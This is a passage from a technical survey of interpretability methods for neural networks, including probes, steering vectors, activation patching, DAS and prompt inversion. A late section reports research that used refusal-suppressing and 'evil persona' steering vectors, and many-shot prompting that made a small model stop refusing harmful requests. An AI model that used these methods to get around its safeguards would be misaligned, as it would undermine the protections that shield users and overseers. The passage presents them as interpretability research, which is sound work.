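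But the dictionary also contained features that were active on plural nouns and had no effect on the verb when Solinsky and Pakhomov changed them. Someone who looked only at when the features were active would describe both kinds as "plural noun". SAEs can therefore supply good candidates for the features a network uses, but someone still has to test them.

### Starting from the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the detour through activations by dividing up the weights, which determine the function completely. In its latest version, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

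$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top,$$

where each part reads one direction $V_c$ and writes along another, $U_c$. Training looks for parts that add up to the original weights, of which as few as possible are needed for any one input. It also requires the output to survive the removal of any combination of the unneeded parts, and tests this with combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible. In the shape-and-colour network with $h = (s, c)$, the first weight matrix is the sum of a part that carries shape and a part that carries colour. The colour part can go for every picture without changing the output, so this method would count it as unneeded, however well a probe reads colour from the hidden layer. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with a sparse dictionary,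 it gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of active parts, and its parts were about as easy to interpret. They also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the weights involved in the model's predictions about emotions. The model is tiny by current standards, and whether the method works at the scale of leading models remains open.

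## What changing a direction shows about its use

The first criticism was that a probe cannot show whether a network uses a direction. Researchers can test this by changing the activation along that direction and watching the output. Lee and colleagues' definition already requires such a test, as does the intervention sense described by Park and colleagues. The three main versions of the test are to change the activation by a tiny amount, change it by an amount the researcher chooses, or replace part of it with a value from another input.

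### A tiny nudge

Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The researcher collects examples of a concept, such as striped pictures, along with random other pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector $v$. Let $g_k(h)$ be the score that the remaining layers give to class $k$ when the activation is $h$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is the directional derivative

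$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k(h + \epsilon v) - g_k(h)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k(h)^\top v,$$

where the second equality requires $g_k$ to be smooth at $h$. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from class $k$ whose sensitivity is positive. According to *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026), a score near 1 indicates a mostly positive influence, a score near 0 a mostly negative one, and a score near 0.5 a neutral one. The concept vector depends on which random pictures the classifier saw, so the usual procedure, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes it, is to repeat the test with several random sets, average the scores, and check with a t-test that the result is not due to chance.

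In the shape-and-colour network, where $h = (s, c)$ and $y = h_1$, the gradient of the output with respect to $h$ is (1, 0). The sensitivity is therefore 1 along the shape direction and 0 along the colour direction, so this test distinguishes the two properties, which a probe could not do.

A positive sensitivity means that a very small push along $v$ raises the class score at that input. A larger change may have a different effect. For example, if $y = \min(h_1, 1)$ and a picture has $h_1 = 3$, the sensitivity is zero, but reducing $h_1$ to zero would lower $y$ from 1 to 0. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) therefore replaces the derivative with a finite step, which accounts for the nonlinearity of the later layers.

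The choice of vector causes a more serious problem. Suppose $h = (s + d,\; d)$ and $y = h_2$, where $d$ is an unrelated property such as a light or dark background. A classifier for shape learns weights proportional to (1, −1), because $h_1 - h_2 = s$. The output's sensitivity along this direction, scaled to length 1, is −0.71 for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0. This looks like a strong negative influence of shape on the output, but turning a circle into a square moves the activation by (2, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

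*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports the same problem in trained networks, where concept vectors taken from classifier weights can give arbitrary TCAV scores for concepts that don't affect the output. In a controlled test with synthetic pictures of birds, noise in such a vector made the influence of wings look negative when it was positive. The paper proposes using the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes, which is (1, 0) in the example above. Even this direction may mix concepts, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the vector for one concept can be entangled with another concept, so a high score may reflect the influence of either.

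### A push and a swap

Steering replaces the tiny change to $h$ with a finite one, giving $h + \alpha v$, and shows how the later layers respond to a change of that size. But the researcher chooses $\alpha$, and the network may never produce a value that large on its own.

Activation patching avoids this choice by copying values from the model's run on another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on the first text, stores one component's activation, and substitutes it when running the model on the second text. If the answer changes to "Paris", the component matters for recalling the location.

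To test a single direction $v$ of length 1, the researcher copies only the coordinate along it. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations for the two inputs, patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

In the shape-and-colour network, a red square is (1, 1) and a blue circle is (−1, −1). Patching the circle's value along the shape direction into the square's representation gives (−1, 1), and the output changes to "circle". Patching along the colour direction instead gives (1, −1), and the output remains "square".

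Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction to swap. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network follows, such as "first work out which name occurs twice, then answer with the other one". DAS then looks for the part of the activation that holds the algorithm's intermediate variable:

1. Pick two inputs, a base and a source.
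2. Run the algorithm on the base, but give the intermediate variable the value it has for the source. The result is the target answer.
3. Rotate the network's activations for both inputs with an orthogonal matrix $R$, replace the first few coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
4. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the network's output matches the target answer. The network's own weights stay fixed.

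The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new input pairs for which the output matches the target. If it is high, the chosen coordinates control the output as the algorithm's variable would. Because the coordinates come from real activations, this is stronger evidence than steering with an arbitrary $\alpha$.

### A swap that opens a new route

The patching formula uses $v$ twice, first to read a coordinate $v^\top h$ from both activations and then to write the difference back along $v$. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) point out that the reading and the writing can depend on two unrelated directions. One is disconnected, so it differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, so it would affect the output but hardly varies between inputs. Patching along their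 sum reads from the disconnected direction and writes to the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5).

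| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the first or second unit alone leaves the output unchanged, but patching along their sum, $(1, 1, 0)$, changes it exactly as patching the third unit does. The source and base runs have coordinates $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$ along this direction, so the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the base. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second has a weight of 2, so the output rises by 4. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the network carries the number along $(1, 1, 0)$, although the second unit is zero in every normal run.

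They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already found that, in this task, four attention heads (separate attention mechanisms within a layer) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a small two-layer network that processes each position separately, seemed to play almost no part.

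Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal among the hidden units of this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes to a residual stream with only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on its output. The table shows the results of patching between sentences with opposite name orders. A shift of 0% means the odds between the two names did not change on average, and a shift above 100% usually means the wrong name became more likely than the right one. The last column gives the share of answers that flipped.

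| Patched part | Shift in log odds (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP: all hidden units | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: learned direction without its ignored part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream: everything | 123.6 | 54.8 |

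In the MLP, the learned direction had a considerable effect on the odds, but most of it disappeared when the researchers removed the part that the MLP's output ignores. Swapping all the hidden units made the model slightly more confident in the right name. This is what one would expect from a disconnected direction combined with a dormant one. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. (The ignored part there is the part that the name-copying heads do not read.)

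Another explanation is that the MLP contains two representations of name order whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because, by their argument, nearly every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it should contain such a direction. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones when computing the patch's effect, and DAS found a direction that shifted the odds even more. The effect therefore depends on the MLP's position rather than on what it has learned.

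The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, DAS found a direction in an MLP that made the model replace one answer with the other, but the effect vanished without the part of the direction that the model ignores. Makelov and colleagues proved that any such patch corresponds to a simple edit of the MLP's weights with the same effect at that position. This may explain why researchers can successfully edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

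### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of DAS reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as genuine facts about distributed representations, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third unit, (0, 0, 1), carries the number. But this direction also has an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because raising $h_3$ by 0.8 and lowering $h_2$ by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. Patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5.

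This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. But the supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ also passes, because removing its ignored part leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore cannot distinguish the two in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in this example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange the roles of the two directions. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix units from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

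Wu and colleagues also argue that the MLP experiment failed to find anything, because the direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, while DAS reached about 85% in their own study of another model. A shift in log odds can look large without changing any answers. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds shift by about 50%. They also object that the fact experiments trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only implement the rule "return the source's answer", and would probably fail on other facts.

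Makelov and colleagues defend the log-odds measure because several components usually contribute to an answer, so a real contribution from one of them may not flip it. But the two groups largely agree about GPT-2. Neither thinks the MLP direction explains how the model keeps track of the names. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both sets of results support testing on many new examples. Makelov and colleagues also recommend patching the residual stream, through which all the information has to pass, and checking which components write to and read from the direction.

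### When any network matches any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, so it can only find variables that lie along directions. This seems unnecessarily strict, since a network might store a variable in a curved way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) remove this restriction by replacing the rotation with an alignment map $\phi$, which can be any invertible function. To make a swap, they apply $\phi$, replace some coordinates, and apply $\phi^{-1}$.

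They proved that some $\phi$ makes any network match any algorithm perfectly on such swaps, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are;
- no two inputs have the same activation at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it;
- the network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network and the algorithm both solve the task.

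These conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second if they compute with unlimited precision. Roughly, the theorem holds because a sufficiently flexible map can distinguish inputs by their activations and assign each input whatever value the algorithm requires. The inverse map can then send each swapped combination of values to an activation that produces the right answer.

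The shape-and-colour network shows how empty such a match can be. Consider an algorithm that first computes $t = s \cdot c$ and then outputs $t \cdot c$. Its answer is always $s$, since $c^2 = 1$, but it takes a pointless detour through $t$. For the four activations that pictures produce, let

$$\phi(s, c) = (s \cdot c,\; c).$$

Suppose the base is a red square, $(1, 1)$, and the source is a blue square, $(1, -1)$. The algorithm replaces $t = 1$ with $t = -1$ and outputs −1, or "circle". In the network, $\phi$ turns the base into (1, 1), the swap changes this to (−1, 1), and $\phi^{-1}$ turns it into the activation for a red circle, so the output is also −1. The two outputs match for every pair of pictures, although the network only copies $s$ and never multiplies.

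A linear swap cannot produce this match, because the output after the swap is a weighted sum of the two shapes and two colours. The algorithm's answer is a product of three of these four values, which no threshold on a weighted sum can reproduce. Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out the false explanation.

Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments. They trained a small network to take four vectors and decide whether the first two are equal exactly when the last two are. The accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the third layer when they used linear maps, which suggested that the intermediate results were no longer present in that layer. Accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer when they used nonlinear maps. The most flexible maps achieved more than 80% accuracy even in a network with random weights.

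They also tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task of identifying the right name. Nonlinear maps reached nearly 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size, although these models could not do the task and so did not even satisfy the theorem's last condition. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the map's training data, so the map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a general mechanism.

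The LRH uses linearity as a claim about networks, but these results also require it, or some similar restriction, on the maps researchers use to test them. Without one, the test is uninformative. A successful swap with a linear map is still informative because it could have failed. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But the maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

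A failed linear swap is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the variable or may store it in a form that no rotation isolates. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify counting the parallel with training as evidence for the LRH, though they find it tempting. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features. Testing on genuinely new inputs is also a useful restriction and does not assume that features are linear.

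### Directions that detect and directions that produce

If encoding and use went together, the direction that best detects a concept should also be good at producing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested this on SAE features from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first compared each feature's direction with the model's word vectors and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. Call this list $\ell$. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which the feature is most active, the input score is

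$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral text "In my experience," with and without strongly amplifying the feature. They took the token in $\ell$ that the model ranked highest and computed

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}},$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank, and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

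Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero, and in the last third this was reversed. One feature from layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair.

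Selecting features with high output scores improved steering. In Arad and colleagues' runs on AxBench, a standard benchmark for steering methods, SAE features from two layers of the larger model scored 0.29 and 0.39 without selection and 0.55 and 0.47 with it. They describe a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's original results of 0.19 and 0.14, so selection accounts for only part of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

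The model may still use a feature with a low output score, because the score counts only the tokens that the feature's direction promotes directly. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, but later layers may turn them into something that affects the answer. Even the "primary" feature had an effect, since the model continued as if it had just read that word.

A direction can perfectly separate two kinds of input and still fail to steer the model as intended. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, tested Gemma 2 2B with questions on 50 invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. The difference between the groups' average activations also separated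 them perfectly, but adding it to the model's activations made the model invent more answers instead of fewer.

They compared this detection direction with a control direction, built from word vectors to favour cautious openings such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine between the two was −0.06, so they were almost perpendicular. A second detection direction, also built from word vectors, had a cosine of 0.12 with the control direction, an angle of about 83°. Adding this second detection direction did reduce invented answers, from about 70% to 40%.

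Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between detection and control directions does not predict whether steering works. In Gemma, one direction built from word vectors both detects and controls whether the model puts code markers around its answers, yet a direction calculated from the activations for the same behaviour is nearly perpendicular to it. Llama 3.2 1B also has a large angle between its detection and control directions, but it declined to answer any question about invented things, so the relevant information must have reached its output by some other route.

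Steering with the detection direction turned 15° towards the control direction raised the share of declined answers for the more plausible inventions from 13%, with no steering, to 60%. This comparison doesn't show how much the turn itself contributed. In a smaller test with 20 invented things, the share was between 80% and 90% at every angle from 0° to 90°.

### Why steering is unreliable

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual inputs. In a master's thesis, Joschka Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the reasons using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. (He is the third Braun in this account.) For each question $i$, the method records one activation $h_i^+$ with the answer that shows the behaviour and another, $h_i^-$, with the answer that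 does not. The steering vector is the average difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big).$$

Braun found two predictors of reliable steering. One is directional agreement, the cosine between the individual differences and $v$. Suppose one behaviour gives the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), and another gives (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both have the steering vector (1, 0), but the cosines are 0.71 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second. Most of each difference in the second behaviour cancels out in the average, and Braun's results suggest that steering it would be less reliable.

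The other predictor is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along $v$. If the two groups overlap, the same shift may be enough for some questions but too small or unnecessary for others.

Directional agreement also measures how well the subspace sense of the LRH holds, which requires all the differences to be parallel. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. This fits the data, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one steering method, so other differences between the behaviours could also make steering unreliable.

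Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting directions for the same behaviour were clearly different, but they worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same sets of questions. A successful steering vector is therefore only one of several directions that can have similar effects on a behaviour. This can happen, for instance, if the directions differ mainly in parts that hardly affect the output.

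### How far intervention repairs the hypothesis

If a direction counts as a feature under the LRH only when an intervention along it has the right effect, the colour direction in the shape-and-colour network no longer qualifies. This requirement answers the first criticism for the features that researchers have tested, but it makes the LRH a separate claim about each of them. It does not give a complete list of features, because an intervention can only test a direction that a person or an algorithm has already proposed.

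Showing that a network uses a direction requires both an effect on the output when the direction is changed and evidence from the network's normal operation. For the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues checked which components write to it. Only the heads already known to signal the position of the repeated name wrote different values for the two name orders. Together with the successful patch, this makes a good case that GPT-2 uses the direction.

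Patching a direction tests only how later layers use it. A researcher can establish that the coordinate along that direction controls the output without knowing which inputs make it high or low, because its value depends on all the nonlinear layers before it.

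## Why a direction inside the network has no single counterpart among inputs

Even when a network clearly uses a direction $v$, the linear representation hypothesis gives no rule for translating the coordinate $v^\top h$ into a statement about pixels or words. Walker and colleagues make the related objection that researchers apply the hypothesis to each layer separately, so they must also relate the features they find in one part of a network to the rest of it.

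### Carrying a direction back through the layers

The obvious way to translate a direction is to ask which small change in the input would raise the reading. Let $h(x)$ be the activation for input $x$, and let $J(x)$ be its Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial h_i / \partial x_j$. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the activation by about $J(x)\,\delta$, so the reading changes by about

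$$v^\top J(x)\,\delta = \big(J(x)^\top v\big)^\top \delta.$$

The gradient of the reading, $J(x)^\top v$, points in the input direction along which the reading rises fastest. If all the earlier layers were affine, so that $h = Wx + b$, the gradient would be $W^\top v$ for every input, and $v$ would have one counterpart. In a nonlinear network, the gradient depends on $x$.

Two units are enough to see this. Let

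$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad v = (1, 1).$$

| Input $x$ | Active units | Activation $h$ | Reading $v^\top h$ | Gradient $J(x)^\top v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | both | (3, 1) | 4 | (2, 0) |
| (1, 2) | first | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 1) |
| (−1, −2) | second | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 0) | neither | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Each row gives a translation that is exact within its own linear region. Where both units are active, the reading is $2x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. Raising $x_2$ increases the reading where only the first unit is active and decreases it where only the second is. Whether $v$ represents more or less of $x_2$ therefore depends on the region.

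When an input crosses from one region into the next, a unit switches on or off, and the gradient gains or loses that unit's weights multiplied by its entry in $v$. For example, switching off the second unit changes the gradient from (2, 0) to (2, 0) − (1, −1) = (1, 1). In a wide network, one switch may change the gradient very little, but two dissimilar inputs can differ in whether thousands of units are on or off.

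Even within one region, $v$ has two possible counterparts. One is the gradient, and the other is the input change $u$ that moves the activation along $v$, so that $J(x)\,u = v$. In the first row of the table, both point along $x_1$. They differ if $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. At the input (2, 1), the gradient is then (1, 1), but moving the input that way also changes $h_2$. The change that raises $h_1$ alone is (0, 1). The earlier distinction between probes and steering vectors therefore also applies to inputs.

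### From a reading or an activation to an input

In the original example, the inputs (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 4) all give the reading 4, so the reading doesn't determine the input. This would also be true of a linear network, but there the inputs with a given reading would form a straight line, and the same direction would lead away from it at every point. Here they form a bent line that runs vertically from (2, −2) to (2, 2) and continues diagonally to the left at both ends.

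Steering can also correspond to different input changes, depending on the starting input. The input (2, 1) has the activation (3, 1), and adding $v$ gives (4, 2), which is the activation for the input (3, 1). In this case, steering is equivalent to raising $x_1$ by 1. But the inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) share the activation (3, 0), and adding $v$ gives (4, 1), which only the input (2.5, 1.5) produces. Steering is then equivalent to an input change of (1.5, −0.5) from (1, 2) and of (2.5, −1.5) from (0, 3).

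Some steered activations match no input. Subtracting $2v$ from (3, 1) gives (1, −1), and a ReLU layer cannot output a negative number. The later layers will still compute an output from (1, −1).

### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued that a direction has a reliable meaning only within a linear region, which is a polytope (a shape with flat sides), or within a group of similar neighbouring regions. They mostly looked forwards from a hidden layer rather than back to the input, but the same difficulty arises either way because the affine map changes from region to region.

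Scaling an activation keeps its direction but can change the direction of the next layer's output. An activation's length can therefore affect which features are present in later layers, as well as how strong they are. Suppose the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 2)$. Multiplying the activation (3, 1) by 3 changes the output from (2, 0) to (8, 1), which points in a different direction because the second unit has switched on. In the image classifier InceptionV1, scaling up a hidden layer's activation for a picture of a cougar changed the prediction to "cheetah".

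Critics replied that this is unsurprising, because nobody should expect a network to behave normally on activations far larger than any it usually produces. Black and colleagues agree, and argue that directions are valid only within some range, which the LRH does not specify. They also concede that scaling often leads to a related category (a cheetah is still a big cat), which suggests that directions keep part of their meaning.

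They expected the boundaries between regions to mark the range, so that the predicted class would change where an activation crosses many of them. The evidence only partly supported this. As they scaled an activation down, it crossed a dense band of boundaries about halfway to zero. But as they scaled it up, the predicted class often changed in places with few boundaries. In a related test, boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. This difference was absent in an untrained network and grew in later layers.

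One of their results favours the LRH. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard method, to extract directions from GPT-2 small and InceptionV1, and most of these directions seemed to keep a single meaning across many regions. Some directions may therefore mean nearly the same thing everywhere, even though the mathematics does not guarantee it.

Another objection is that many networks use smooth functions such as GELU, a rounded version of ReLU, and so have no sharp regions. Earlier mathematical work, which Black and colleagues cite, handles this by letting a unit be partly on. The gradient then changes gradually instead of in jumps, but it still depends on the input. There are also too many regions for anyone to describe one by one, because their number grows exponentially with the number of units. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the gain in accuracy was worth the added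 complexity.

### Words have nothing in between

With images, researchers can at least follow the gradient a short way by changing the pixels slightly. A language model takes tokens as input, and there is no input partway between "cat" and "dog". The model converts each token into a vector, so researchers can calculate the gradient of a reading with respect to that vector. But moving the vector slightly along the gradient produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any token.

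If a researcher could choose the input vectors freely, every activation would be within reach. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved this for blocks that normalise their input, as most current transformers do. Such a block computes $g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where LN (layer normalisation) rescales its input to a standard size. To find an input that produces a desired output $y$, one has to solve

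$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Since $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ is bounded, $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is too. The right-hand side therefore maps a large enough ball into itself, so a solution exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Without the added $x$ and the normalisation, a two-layer network with ReLU or GELU units can be unable to produce some vectors from any input, such as (1, −1) in the example.

Jiang and Haghtalab used this freedom to make GPT-2's last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which the model could not have seen in training. But the input vectors did not have to correspond to tokens. The theorem guarantees that every activation has an input that produces it, but that input may not be readable text. Jiang and Haghtalab state that their results do not apply directly to prompts.

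### Recovering a prompt from its activations

An activation produced by real text can identify the prompt it came from. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability 1, different prompts give a transformer different activations at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights and a finite number of training steps.

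In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the activations for two prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have zero probability of landing in. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. They also show that gradient descent does not move the weights into that set.

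"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" reports that no two of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, produced the same activations in any of six language models. It also presents an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from one layer's activations at all token positions. SIPIT tries tokens in the first position until one produces the given activation at that position, fixes that token, and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

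This does not contradict the ReLU example, in which (1, 2) and (0, 3) shared an activation. ReLU is not smooth, and the example allows any pair of numbers as input, whereas prompts form a finite set with gaps between its members. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) draws a similar distinction between arbitrary inputs, on which transformers are not invertible, and token inputs, on which they are.

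An invertible model doesn't solve the translation problem, because inversion takes an activation and returns a prompt, while a direction is neither an activation nor a set of activations. In the two-unit example, the inputs (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 4) have the activations (3, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 0). These are all different, so an algorithm like SIPIT could recover each input. But all three activations have the same reading along $v$, and recovering the inputs doesn't show what they have in common.

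SIPIT uses search to find which prompt produced an activation. It does not identify which part or property of the prompt made a reading high, and changing one word might leave that reading the same or reverse its sign. The theorem also holds for untrained models, so invertibility alone gives no information about the features a model has learned. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude only that when a probe fails, the cause cannot be missing information in the activations. This is compatible with the second criticism, which concerns how to describe that information.

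### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost never matches the activation of any prompt. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one of them. A researcher therefore usually cannot find a direction's counterpart among inputs by inverting an activation before and after steering and comparing the two texts.

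Usually, though, a steering vector is the difference between two averages of the model's own activations, not a random vector. Mishra and colleagues' result covers this case if each average is over at least two prompts. With one prompt on each side, the result could fail, because adding $h_A - h_B$ to $h_B$ gives exactly $h_A$, the other prompt's activation. The paper also shows that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations will almost certainly differ at the next.

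They tested the result on three chat models with up to about a billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model an "evil" persona. SIPIT recovered the prompts from normal activations, but with steered activations it always failed at the first token. When they instead picked the token with the closest activation at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back. That prompt produced the model's normal answer, not the steered one.

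SIPIT considers only prompts of the same length, so Mishra and colleagues also tried adding up to 64 example conversations before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering. But adding more examples moved its activations further from those produced by steering.

The theorem is limited because it concerns only exact matches. Even adding a vector of length 0.000001 would produce an activation that no prompt shares, although the model would behave as before. The more important question is whether steered activations are close to ones that prompts produce, and Mishra and colleagues leave a general answer to future work. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding in real computers, although experiments on a heavily rounded model gave similar results.

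In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far steering goes beyond natural changes. They gave a Qwen model examples of verbs changing from present to past tense, and a Llama model examples of English words with their Spanish translations. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. The difference in activations between the two versions is a natural change, because it results from a change in the text. They then tested whether a steering vector could restore the right answers in the shuffled version.

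Steering worked only when the vector was very large. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They had 54% of the effect of copying the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later ones in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. Vectors of natural length had almost no effect. Copying the activation at the chosen layer alone had less than 2% of the full effect, so the successful vectors were not just recreating what the correct prompt does at that layer. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the ratios may not be typical.

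Researchers also found an edit that does have a recognisable counterpart among inputs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they changed part of the state in the activations while leaving the written text as it was. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. It continued as if earlier moves had led to the edited state. An ordinary steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases in the first version, but at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that holds the state.

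Steering along a straight line between two natural activations can also pass outside the range of natural activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop. If these averages were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from all seven averages.

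When Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the straight line, the model's answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, but when they moved it along the loop, the answer passed through the days in order. Results were similar for months, letters and ages. For ages, the distance between two activations along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for the straight-line distance.

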